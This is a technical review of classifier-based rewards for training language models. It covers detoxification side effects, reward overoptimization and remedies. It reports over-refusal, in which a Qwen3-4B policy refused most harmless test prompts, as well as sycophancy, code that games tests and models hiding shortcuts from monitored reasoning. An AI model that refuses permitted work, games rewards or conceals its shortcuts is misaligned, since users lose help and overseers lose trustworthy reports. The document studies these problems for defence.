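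A reward trained on human preferences can instead make summaries longer. On a dataset of Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues compared their classifier-trained policy with an earlier one trained on human choices between summaries. Their policy's summaries averaged 26.6 tokens, down from 27.7 for their starting model, while the preference-trained policy's averaged 37.1. The classifier classified 99.4% of the classifier-trained policy's summaries as supported, compared with 94.6% of the preference-trained policy's. The systems also differ in size, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in length, but a longer summary can include more of what readers wanted to know.

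### Detoxification and lost subjects

In the usual toxicity test, a model always has to write 20 tokens, so it can't avoid penalties by stopping early, but it can avoid them by writing about something else. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model, which they detoxified in three ways.

One method removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. Another filtered the output by drawing up to four continuations and returning the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The last was PPLM, which uses a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activations while it generates text. The table gives the share of prompts for which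 at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| All three together | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three annotators judge whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The methods that lowered the Perspective score most also tended to lower the human ratings most, so the reduction in toxicity was real.

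But a high score became weaker evidence of toxicity. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic after detoxification than before, and after the strongest treatments most of the texts that Perspective flagged were harmless. This happened because real toxicity had become rare. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, and the classifier flags all of them plus another 2% by mistake, most flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification then removes 95% of the toxic texts and the number of mistakes stays the same, 80% of the flagged texts are mistakes.

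Many of those mistakes concerned particular groups of people. Among the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept pushing the score down at that point would mainly be training the model not to mention gay people. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the score further would make the text any less toxic to readers.

The model's coverage of some subjects had already worsened. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to each token of a text that someone else wrote. A higher loss means the model predicts such text less well. The strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of an ordinary model a third the size. The loss rose by 7% on the documents Perspective scored as least toxic and by 34% on those it scored as most toxic, which is roughly the effect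 the filter should have.

The loss also rose unevenly on harmless text. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards, it was worse on those about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group in the test before filtering, but their loss then rose the most. The original model was already much worse at predicting tweets in African American English, which toxicity classifiers tend to flag too readily, than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

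A reader would have trouble noticing that texts on a certain subject have become rare, because each individual text can still be good. The annotators found almost no difference between the original and detoxified models in how comprehensible, grammatical or consistent with the prompt the texts were.

The loss can also fail to reveal the problem. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter lets through at least a share ε of every kind of text, it can't raise the loss on a document of n tokens by more than log(1/ε)/n per token. For example, a filter that rejects 99 of every 100 texts that mention female actors raises the loss on a 100-token document about one of them by at most 0.046 per token, which is small compared with a typical loss of more than 2. The similarly small increases that Welbl's output filter caused for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13, therefore don't show that it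 treated the groups alike. Counting how often a model mentions each subject would test this more directly.

### African American English under strong detoxification

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied dialect more closely in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using a medium-sized GPT-2. They measured the model's perplexity on pairs of harmless tweets that express the same thing in African American and white-aligned English, and on other harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

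They tested four methods: an output filter that keeps the least toxic of ten texts, further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, and GeDi, which combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained to separate toxic from non-toxic text. All four made the model less toxic. But PPLM, for example, multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities.

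Before any detoxification, the perplexity of the African American English tweets was about three times that of their white-aligned equivalents. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi's detoxification, so the gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6 nats per token.

The figure of 400 comes from one method, GeDi, at a high setting, and exaggerates what a user would notice. GeDi changes the probability of every token, and a few words it has made almost impossible can enormously raise the perplexity of a whole tweet. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexities were nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 in their main comparison.

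Their test with human judges better shows the practical effect. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English, then asked people to compare each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on the African American English prompts in fluency, style and especially topic. People preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often for these prompts as for the white-aligned ones.

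Xu and colleagues found that, with every detoxification method they tried, the models tended to change the subject when given a prompt in African American English. In one example, the prompt is the start of a tweet, in white-aligned and African American English versions, whose writer confronts a man for disrespecting a woman. A model further trained on non-toxic comments continued the white-aligned version with more about the confrontation, but continued the African American English version with a remark about a dress and being in one's sixties.

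Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Refusing to discuss a religion prevents a chatbot from insulting its followers, but also from answering their questions about it.

### From filters to reinforcement learning

Both teams filtered texts, steered generation or trained on selected examples, and neither trained a policy by reinforcement learning. But Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the biased labels that all these methods depend on, and they expect other methods to cause the same damage. A classifier reward also depends on these labels.

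In theory, output filtering that accepts each text with probability p produces the same distribution as the optimal reinforcement learning policy for the reward log p at β = 1. If the classifier gives a harmless sentence a lower score because of its dialect, both methods make that sentence rarer by the same factor.

With other rewards, the effect can be much larger. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless remark a probability of 0.98 of being non-toxic in white-aligned English and 0.8 in African American English. If the reward is log p and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the white-aligned version's probability to the other's by 1.2. The factor is 7.6 if β is 0.1, and 12 if the reward is the log-odds and β is 1. An output filter that picks the best of four samples can't raise any text's probability more than fourfold, so a policy trained with a small β could remove more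 of the dialect than Welbl's output filter did.

In other respects, reinforcement learning may do less harm. PPLM and GeDi intervene at every token, which probably accounts for some of the broken text that Xu's judges saw, while a classifier reward scores a complete text and the KL penalty keeps it fluent. Filtering the training data prevents a model from learning much about the missing subjects. A policy starts from a model that has already learned about them, so it might still understand a prompt in African American English even if it always replies in white-aligned English. Perplexity on other people's tweets can't distinguish the ability to understand a dialect from the ability to write it. Testing whether reinforcement learning does less harm would require training a policy against a toxicity classifier and comparing the subjects and dialects in its output before and after.

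### A safety reward that taught a model to refuse

For refusals, an experiment with reinforcement learning does exist. The developers of Qwen3Guard used their guard model to make Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, safer against harmful requests and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. Write x for the prompt, t for the model's reasoning and y for its final answer. The guard-only reward is

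r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard model labels both t and y safe, and 0 otherwise

A "controversial" label counts as a failure. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score h(x, y) from WorldPM, a preference-trained reward model, and uses Qwen3Guard's ability to detect refusals:

r(x, t, y) = min(−10, h(x, y)) if t or y is unsafe

r(x, t, y) = min(−5, h(x, y)) if y is a refusal

r(x, t, y) = h(x, y) otherwise

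The reward is therefore at most −10 for an unsafe response and at most −5 for a refusal. A safe answer that attempts the task normally scores higher than a refusal, unless WorldPM gives it a very low helpfulness score.

The training prompts were all harmful requests. The developers had Qwen3-4B answer each one eight times and kept only prompts that produced both safe and unsafe responses, to avoid groups with identical rewards. They then trained with GSPO, a method related to GRPO. They measured safety with another guard model, WildGuard, and a large general model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid testing the policy with the classifier that had supplied its training reward. They also used WildGuard to identify refusals. Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason first, and the table gives results for both modes.

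| Mode and reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

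The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost every test prompt. Of the 2,210 test prompts, 2,000 were harmful, so a policy that refused only those would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported refusal rate of 96.6% covers the whole set, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or nearly two thirds.

The guard-only policy learned to refuse requests that resembled those in its training data, including harmless ones, but it still answered most others. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a baseline, fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. A model that always refused would presumably win almost none of these comparisons. The policy's scores in mathematics, programming and science also hardly changed in direct mode.

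Training also removed most of the safe responses to the test prompts that weren't refusals. Before training, WildGuard rated 64.7% of the direct responses safe and 12.9% were refusals, so at least 51.8% were safe without being refusals. After training, at most 3.4% were. Refusals replaced many answers that a guard model already approved, even though both earn the same maximum reward. This is probably because refusals pass more reliably. In any group where some answers fail, a refusal scores above the average, so training makes refusing more probable even if some of the other answers were fine.

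The guard-only reward does nothing to counter this drift, and the training set had no harmless prompts, so the policy never lost reward by refusing one. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into their safety training and reward helpful answers to them to prevent a collapse into refusals. The hybrid reward instead penalizes refusals even when the request is harmful.

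The hybrid reward prevented the collapse. Refusals fell below their original level, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose slightly. The policy now answered most harmful requests without refusing, and WildGuard accepted 98.1% of its direct responses.

Training reduced the share of responses that WildGuard rated unsafe from 35.3% to 1.9%, a factor of 19. The share that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, a factor of 4. Qwen3-235B was the stricter judge from the start, but the relative gap between the two grew with training. Under the guard-only reward, their ratings almost matched, because a plain refusal is safe by any standard. An answer that engages with a harmful request can give away part of what the user wanted, and guard models may share a tendency to miss this when a larger model doesn't. The policy may have learned to write answers that exploit this tendency, or Qwen3-235B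 may have rated acceptable answers as unsafe. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

The hybrid reward depends on a second narrow classifier, the refusal detector. The developers used the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which finds more than 98% of refusals on two standard test sets. As with toxicity, that figure was measured on ordinary refusals, not those of a policy under pressure to disguise them. A vague, unhelpful answer that never explicitly refuses would avoid the −5 limit and lose reward only through WorldPM's score.

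Both rewards also cover the model's reasoning, so the model can avoid a penalty by leaving its shortcuts out of that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning made it disclose its shortcuts less often but did not make it take fewer.

A policy may also learn to reason so cautiously that the reasoning serves no purpose. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and used a moderation service to score the reasoning and the answers separately. In most cases the reasoning never became harmful, but when it did, the answer usually did too. They describe the cautious reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They suggest that it contributes to needless refusals, because a model can't recognise that a suspicious question is innocent without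 considering what it might mean. The test used only clearly harmful prompts, which are often right to refuse immediately, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

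## Remedies and how well they work

Each remedy changes the classifier, how often it scores the text, the other rewards used with it, or the checks that developers make during and after training. Most of the experiments also use a KL penalty, which keeps the text fluent but does little to prevent exploits that resemble ordinary writing.

### Teaching the classifier to recognize identities

If a toxicity classifier gives worse scores to texts that contain the word "gay", the policy learns to avoid the word. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to correct this error in the classifier before using its score as a reward. They trained a BERT model on six tasks, using 1.8 million labeled online comments published by Jigsaw. Besides judging whether a comment was toxic, the model had to classify the type of toxicity,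 such as a threat or an insult, and identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that the comment mentioned. All six tasks use the same network up to the final layer. Training the network to report mentions of Muslims separately, for example, is meant to make it less likely to treat them as a sign of abuse.

The extra tasks made the classifier more accurate. Its F1 for toxicity rose from 0.77 to 0.89, and the share of toxic comments it missed fell from 29% to 10%. But the toxicity task left out about 396,000 comments that a minority of raters had called toxic, so these figures probably describe only the clearer cases. They also don't show whether the bias fell, because Faal and colleagues did not report false alarms separately for harmless comments that mention identities.

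Faal and colleagues then used the toxicity output to train the smallest GPT-2 with PPO. They generated 20 continuations per prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. Training cut this share from 70% to 4% for toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% for non-toxic prompts. The best alternative they tested, further training on non-toxic text, lowered these shares to 45% and 14%. On harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia, the share fell from 45% to 1.8% for openings about African Americans and from 37% to 3.4% for those about Asian Americans.

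Fluency changed little for most groups. The perplexity of the continuations rose from 71 to 78 for openings about women and fell from 83 to 78 for those about African Americans. For openings about religion it rose from 71 to 95, which suggests that the policy had moved further from ordinary writing on that subject.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the extra tasks, because Faal and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy on the ordinary single-task classifier. The policy may also have learned to change the subject. Their KL target, 18 nats for at most 20 tokens, was loose enough to allow this. Given "Two Asian girls are talking about", the trained policy continued with "the film itself, the studio and the remaining key players in the project". Of the other four published examples, one turns to a team's budget and another to growing a company, although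 neither prompt is about business. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, but toxicity and perplexity scores wouldn't detect one either.

### Scoring every sentence

In ordinary PPO training, the classifier scores only the finished text, so the policy has to work out from many samples which sentence lowered the reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead had Perspective score the text after every sentence. If P is Perspective's toxicity score and y₁ to y_L are the sentences, the reward for sentence j is the fall in toxicity that it causes:

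r_j = P(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − P(y₁ … y_j)

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the first and last scores remain:

r₁ + … + r_L = P(empty text) − P(y) = [1 − P(y)] + [P(empty text) − 1]

The first bracket is the usual reward for the whole text, and the second is a constant. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so sentence rewards have the same optimal policy as the whole-text reward, provided the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards.

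Suppose the empty text scores 0.05, and the text scores 0.10, 0.70 and 0.60 after each of three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.60 and +0.10, so PPO immediately receives a large penalty for the second sentence, which contains the insult. The rewards add up to −0.55, which is the whole-text reward of 0.40 minus the constant 0.95. The third sentence earns a reward only because it dilutes the insult. A whole-text reward also encourages this dilution, because both kinds of reward have the same objective.

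This is an instance of potential-based shaping, a method from 1999 for adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is optimal. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives the main conditions, which are that the scoring function stays fixed during training and that the added rewards use the same discount as the original ones. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same method to spread a preference-trained reward model's single score over many tokens.

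Other ways of rewarding sentences do change the goal. If each sentence received a reward of 1 minus its toxicity, ten harmless sentences would receive about ten times as much as one, and the policy would learn to pad its texts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer outputs. Subtracting each sentence's toxicity from the total reward would instead favour short texts.

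Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write up to 48 tokens after prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the highest toxicity among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. It also shows perplexity and, as a measure of variety, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. Results for the trained policies are averages of three runs.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
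|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.932 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| PPO, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The two PPO runs have the same optimum, so they differ in how efficiently they learned, and enough training might close the gap. Sentence rewards require an extra call to Perspective for every sentence. Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity figures, so readers might notice a smaller improvement than the figures show. A policy that learns faster can also start exploiting the classifier's errors sooner.

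### Giving exploits a price

Adding another reward can penalize easy exploits, such as refusals and empty answers. Wu and colleagues tested this on a different task, in which the language model T5 answers questions using passages from Wikipedia. One classifier labeled each part of a sentence as relevant or not, another labeled each sentence as factual or not, and a third model scored the completeness of the whole answer. The table shows the results of leaving out one of these rewards.

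| Rewards in training | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers more complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factuality reward, it gave short answers and invented facts. Each reward therefore blocked an exploit that the other two encouraged. The balance depends on the weights, though. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 tokens to 75, and the classifiers don't measure which length users would prefer.

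Kim and colleagues assigned different rewards to different prompts when they trained TARS, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a harmful prompt, let s be the highest score that the moderation service gives the answer in any category of harm. For a harmless prompt, let h be the score from the preference-trained reward model, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

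r = 1 if the prompt is harmful and s is below 0.1

r = 1 − s if the prompt is harmful and s is 0.1 or more

r = σ(h) if the prompt is harmless

A response that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets 0. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 to give the policy more freedom to explore. The threshold also helps with GRPO, which they used for training, because when all eight answers to a prompt score below 0.1, they get equal rewards and GRPO can't magnify meaningless differences between them.

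In early runs with only harmful prompts and the safety reward, the reward soon levelled off, responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Mixing in harmless prompts prevented these problems. Half were ordinary requests and half were ambiguous ones that sound dangerous but aren't. Adding the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

Kim and colleagues also tried using the preference-trained reward model for every prompt, including harmful ones. When they plotted resistance to attacks against willingness to answer harmless questions, this approach and the separate safety reward fell on nearly the same curve. The separate reward covered more of the curve, so its main benefit was that a developer could choose a safer model by accepting more refusals.

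The split reward also requires developers to know in advance which training prompts are harmful. On those prompts, a bare refusal still earns the full reward, so the policy has no incentive to offer a safe alternative. Qwen3Guard's developers created that incentive with a hybrid reward that penalizes refusals even of harmful requests.

### Rules as yes-or-no statements

A single safety score doesn't separate a polite refusal from a preachy one. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a project at OpenAI, divided the desired behaviour into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user". A language model acts as the grader. It answers yes or no to each statement, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, φᵢ. The total reward for a response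 is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_help comes from a reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. The features also include the probability that a response falls into each of five broader classes, from ideal to disallowed. The total number of features ranges from 18 to 23, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy.

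To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that the better response in each pair would have a total reward at least 1 higher than the worse one. If R_help is 2.0 for bomb-making instructions and 0.5 for a polite refusal, the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. Weights set by hand generally led to more needless refusals.

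The researchers compared three large chat models without knowing which model wrote each response. The helpfulness-only model was trained with R_help as its only reward. Another was trained with a reward model also trained on human safety ratings.

| Training reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
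| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules made the model slightly less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. The first model trained on human ratings refused every harmless test request because the data contained too few examples of refusals with low ratings, so Mu and colleagues had to add such examples and train again. With rules, the grader penalizes a needless refusal directly whenever the policy writes one.

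This method depends on a capable grader. Average accuracy on the statements was 94% for the largest grader, 75% for one that had used about 0.5% as much computing power, and 44% for the smallest. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. The method also covers only qualities that someone can state as a rule. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. A policy that overused a harmless word would break a rule only if someone had written one against it.

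### Looking for exploits in the reward model

An exploit and a good answer can receive the same reward but affect the reward model's internal activations differently. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small network, the auditor, to tell them apart from these activations. Its training examples came from people's preferred answers and from another language model, the hacker, that tried to obtain high rewards without being caught. In a later stage, the auditor stays fixed while developers train the real policy on

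R_gated = R × A^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets the severity. In a test on high-scoring answers, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine ones and 0.89 for exploits, but the auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with these scores would have gated rewards of 0.72 and 0.04.

The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A sycophantic answer gives in to a user who is wrong. Gaming means passing visible software tests without solving the general problem. The ensemble averages the scores of several reward models.

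| | Before training | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Ensemble | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Code that games tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

The auditor reduced helpfulness only slightly in the sycophancy test, to 78.6 from 79.2 with plain PPO, while the KL penalty reduced it to 70.1. But an auditor works best on the kinds of exploit it was trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, while transfer to or from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

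These experiments used general reward models, so the method would need some adapting for a narrow classifier. The auditor needs access to the classifier's activations, which an online service such as Perspective doesn't provide. Training the auditor also uses a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, whereas toxicity datasets usually contain separate comments. Multiplying only makes sense for positive rewards, because detecting an exploit with log-odds of −4 would raise its reward towards zero.

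*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find exploits after training. If the trained model is the optimal policy, texts that have become much more probable must have scored well. A network learns to pick out the trained model's response from among the original model's responses to the same prompt, and its score serves as a reconstruction of the reward. A sparse autoencoder then splits this score into contributions from many features, such as hedging or repetition. With a few hundred known exploits, developers can find the features that contribute unusually much to their scores, then retrain the model with a penalty on those features.

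Across five reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. In an experiment with a gold reward, retraining cut the gap between the training reward and the gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41, while a KL penalty cut it only to 1.42. In a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. A developer who uses a classifier reward can already compute that reward, so the method's main value for that developer would be to show which features the policy has learned to exploit. The method can't detect a kind of exploit that nobody has examples of, and it is useful only after the developer has done the flawed training run.

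Both methods change the reward, so they also change what the policy has an incentive to hide. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, warn that interventions during training encourage models to disguise their exploits. A fixed auditor is also a classifier, and it misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers in the tests. Further training can favour the exploits it misses.

### Stopping early and scoring with another classifier

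Training often brings real improvement before exploits take over, so developers can stop it early enough to avoid them. The idealized classifier described earlier, which is 99.9% accurate but gives its highest score to a few bad texts, shows why this happens. The table shows the optimal policy as β falls, with the log-odds as the reward. The last column gives the share of texts that a judge with the same blind spot as the training classifier would rate as good.

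| | KL divergence in nats | Average reward | Texts that are good | Texts the judge calls good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 90% | 99.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 15% | 100% |

Stopping at 1 nat would leave a much better model, but training on to 5.5 nats would ruin it. Between these points, the model is overoptimized, meaning that the target property gets worse while the reward keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from the reward alone.

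The right time to stop training also depends on the exploit. In the auditing experiments, Beigi and colleagues found that the reward and true performance diverged late for sycophancy, earlier for length, and earliest and most abruptly for code. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of exploits in coding tasks varied substantially even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so a safe number of steps in one run may be too many in the next. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs to predict the onset for a new recipe, and used it to find ways of ordering the training tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before exploits took over. For a classifier reward, the simplest approach is to save the policy at intervals and measure the target property without relying on the training reward.

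Human raters can do this, but using a different classifier as the judge is cheaper. This helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. A judge as accurate as the training classifier, but with unrelated errors, would rate about 15% of the final policy's texts as good, which would expose the problem. The judge in the last column would rate all of them as good.

Classifiers trained on the same data are likely to share such a blind spot, even if they differ in size and design. In the Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, mislabelled grids that ended in 7 taught the classifier to accept other invalid grids with that ending. Another classifier trained on the same grids would probably learn the same rule. The policy would then earn high scores from both, and their agreement would seem to confirm that its answers were valid. According to Beigi and colleagues, methods that look for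 disagreement between reward models miss some exploits because the models share the biases of their data.

Several detoxification results have this weakness. Faal and colleagues trained their classifier on comments labelled under Jigsaw's scheme, then measured toxicity with Jigsaw's Perspective API. Scoring a policy trained on Perspective with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw's data, would be a similarly weak check. A better judge would be trained on texts collected elsewhere and labelled by different people under different instructions, as long as those instructions still describe the property the developers want.

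The measured size of an improvement can depend considerably on the judge. Mu and colleagues tested their models on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The rules reduced unsafe responses from 30.7% to 4.0%, a factor of nearly 8, as measured by the same grader that had supplied the training reward. Measured by Llama Guard 2, a guard model from another company, the reduction was from 14.3% to 4.8%, a factor of 3. Differences in what the judges count as unsafe may explain some of this gap. The Llama Guard 2 result still supports the conclusion that the model became safer, with a more conservative estimate of the gain.

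Using the outside judge to choose among saved versions of the policy also selects for that judge's errors, though far more weakly than training does. The final test therefore needs raters or a classifier that had no role in training or in choosing the version. It also has to compare the policy's texts with the reference model's by subject, dialect and length, which no toxicity score measures.

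## How preference-trained reward models differ from narrow classifiers

A preference-trained reward model and a narrow classifier can both be language models with an extra layer that outputs a number. But their labels mean different things, so a high score also means something different, and a policy can exploit the two models in different ways.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the standard recipe. The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers assume that every response to a prompt x has a hidden reward, and that the probability of a person preferring the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), as in the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. For a pair with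 winner w and loser l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

If the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points lower.

A two-class classifier uses the same function σ, but applies it to the log-odds s(y) of a single text:

loss = −log σ( s(y) ) if the label is positive

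loss = −log σ( −s(y) ) if the label is negative

The classifier's loss depends on whether each text's score is above or below zero. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two texts' scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. DPO uses the same loss formula with β log(π/ρ) as the reward, where π and ρ are the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model assign to the text.

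### Labels, prompts and training texts

| | Narrow classifier | Preference-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What a label means | This text is toxic, or it isn't | This response is better than that one |
| Attributes behind the label | One, defined in advance | Whatever influenced the person's choice |
| Role of the prompt | Often ignored | Always part of the input |
| Usual training texts | Reviews, comments and posts by people | Responses from the starting model or similar ones |
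| Range of the score | 0 to 1 as a probability, unlimited as log-odds | Unlimited |

Preference labels are relative, so the scores learned from them have no natural zero. If both responses to a dangerous request are harmful, the annotator still has to pick one, and training raises its score as it would for a good answer. The label doesn't show that neither response is acceptable. A rule like the one in TARS, which gives full reward to any answer with a harm score below 0.1, therefore needs a classifier. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't need a zero, because it mostly compares responses to the same prompt.

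A reward model that reads the prompt is less likely to favour one subject regardless of the prompt, as OpenAI's sentiment reward apparently favoured weddings. But it can learn to reward agreement with whatever the user says, which a classifier that reads only the response can't do.

A reward model has an early advantage over a narrow classifier if its training pairs came from the starting model, because the first texts it scores resemble its training data. Those texts may not resemble anything in the training data of a classifier trained on product reviews. The reward model's advantage shrinks as the policy changes, and it may be small from the start if the developers download a reward model trained on other models' responses.

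### A blend of narrow attributes

A person choosing between two responses may consider safety, accuracy, tone and length together, but the label records only which one they chose. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much various attributes contribute to the scores of reward models trained on such labels. The study used 160,800 of Anthropic's dialogue pairs, which people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one was also trained on Anthropic's pairs.

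GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue as having or lacking 19 features. Revel and colleagues then fitted the equation

r = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error

where f is 1 if the dialogue has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and a varies from prompt to prompt. Each b is the number of points that the feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. For a pure harmlessness classifier, only one of these coefficients should be far from zero.

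Harmlessness, protection of privacy, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment contributed most to the later reward model's scores. Harmlessness added 2.09 points, about a seventh of the range of scores, and eloquence added 0.81. In the earlier version, eloquence had added 1.40 points and harmlessness had subtracted 0.85, perhaps because that version's data had little to do with safety. The Anthropic pairs thus changed the weights, but the score still combined several features. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights of their rules explicitly, whereas a developer who trains on preferences has to estimate the weights afterwards.

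Revel and colleagues tested whether the reward model responds to sentiment itself or to something that usually accompanies it, which a regression can't determine. They had another language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71% of pairs. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. Making the preferred response less positive multiplied the odds of a new disagreement by 1.13, and making the rejected one more positive multiplied them by 1.12. The reward model thus behaves slightly like a sentiment classifier, though nobody asked annotators to judge sentiment.

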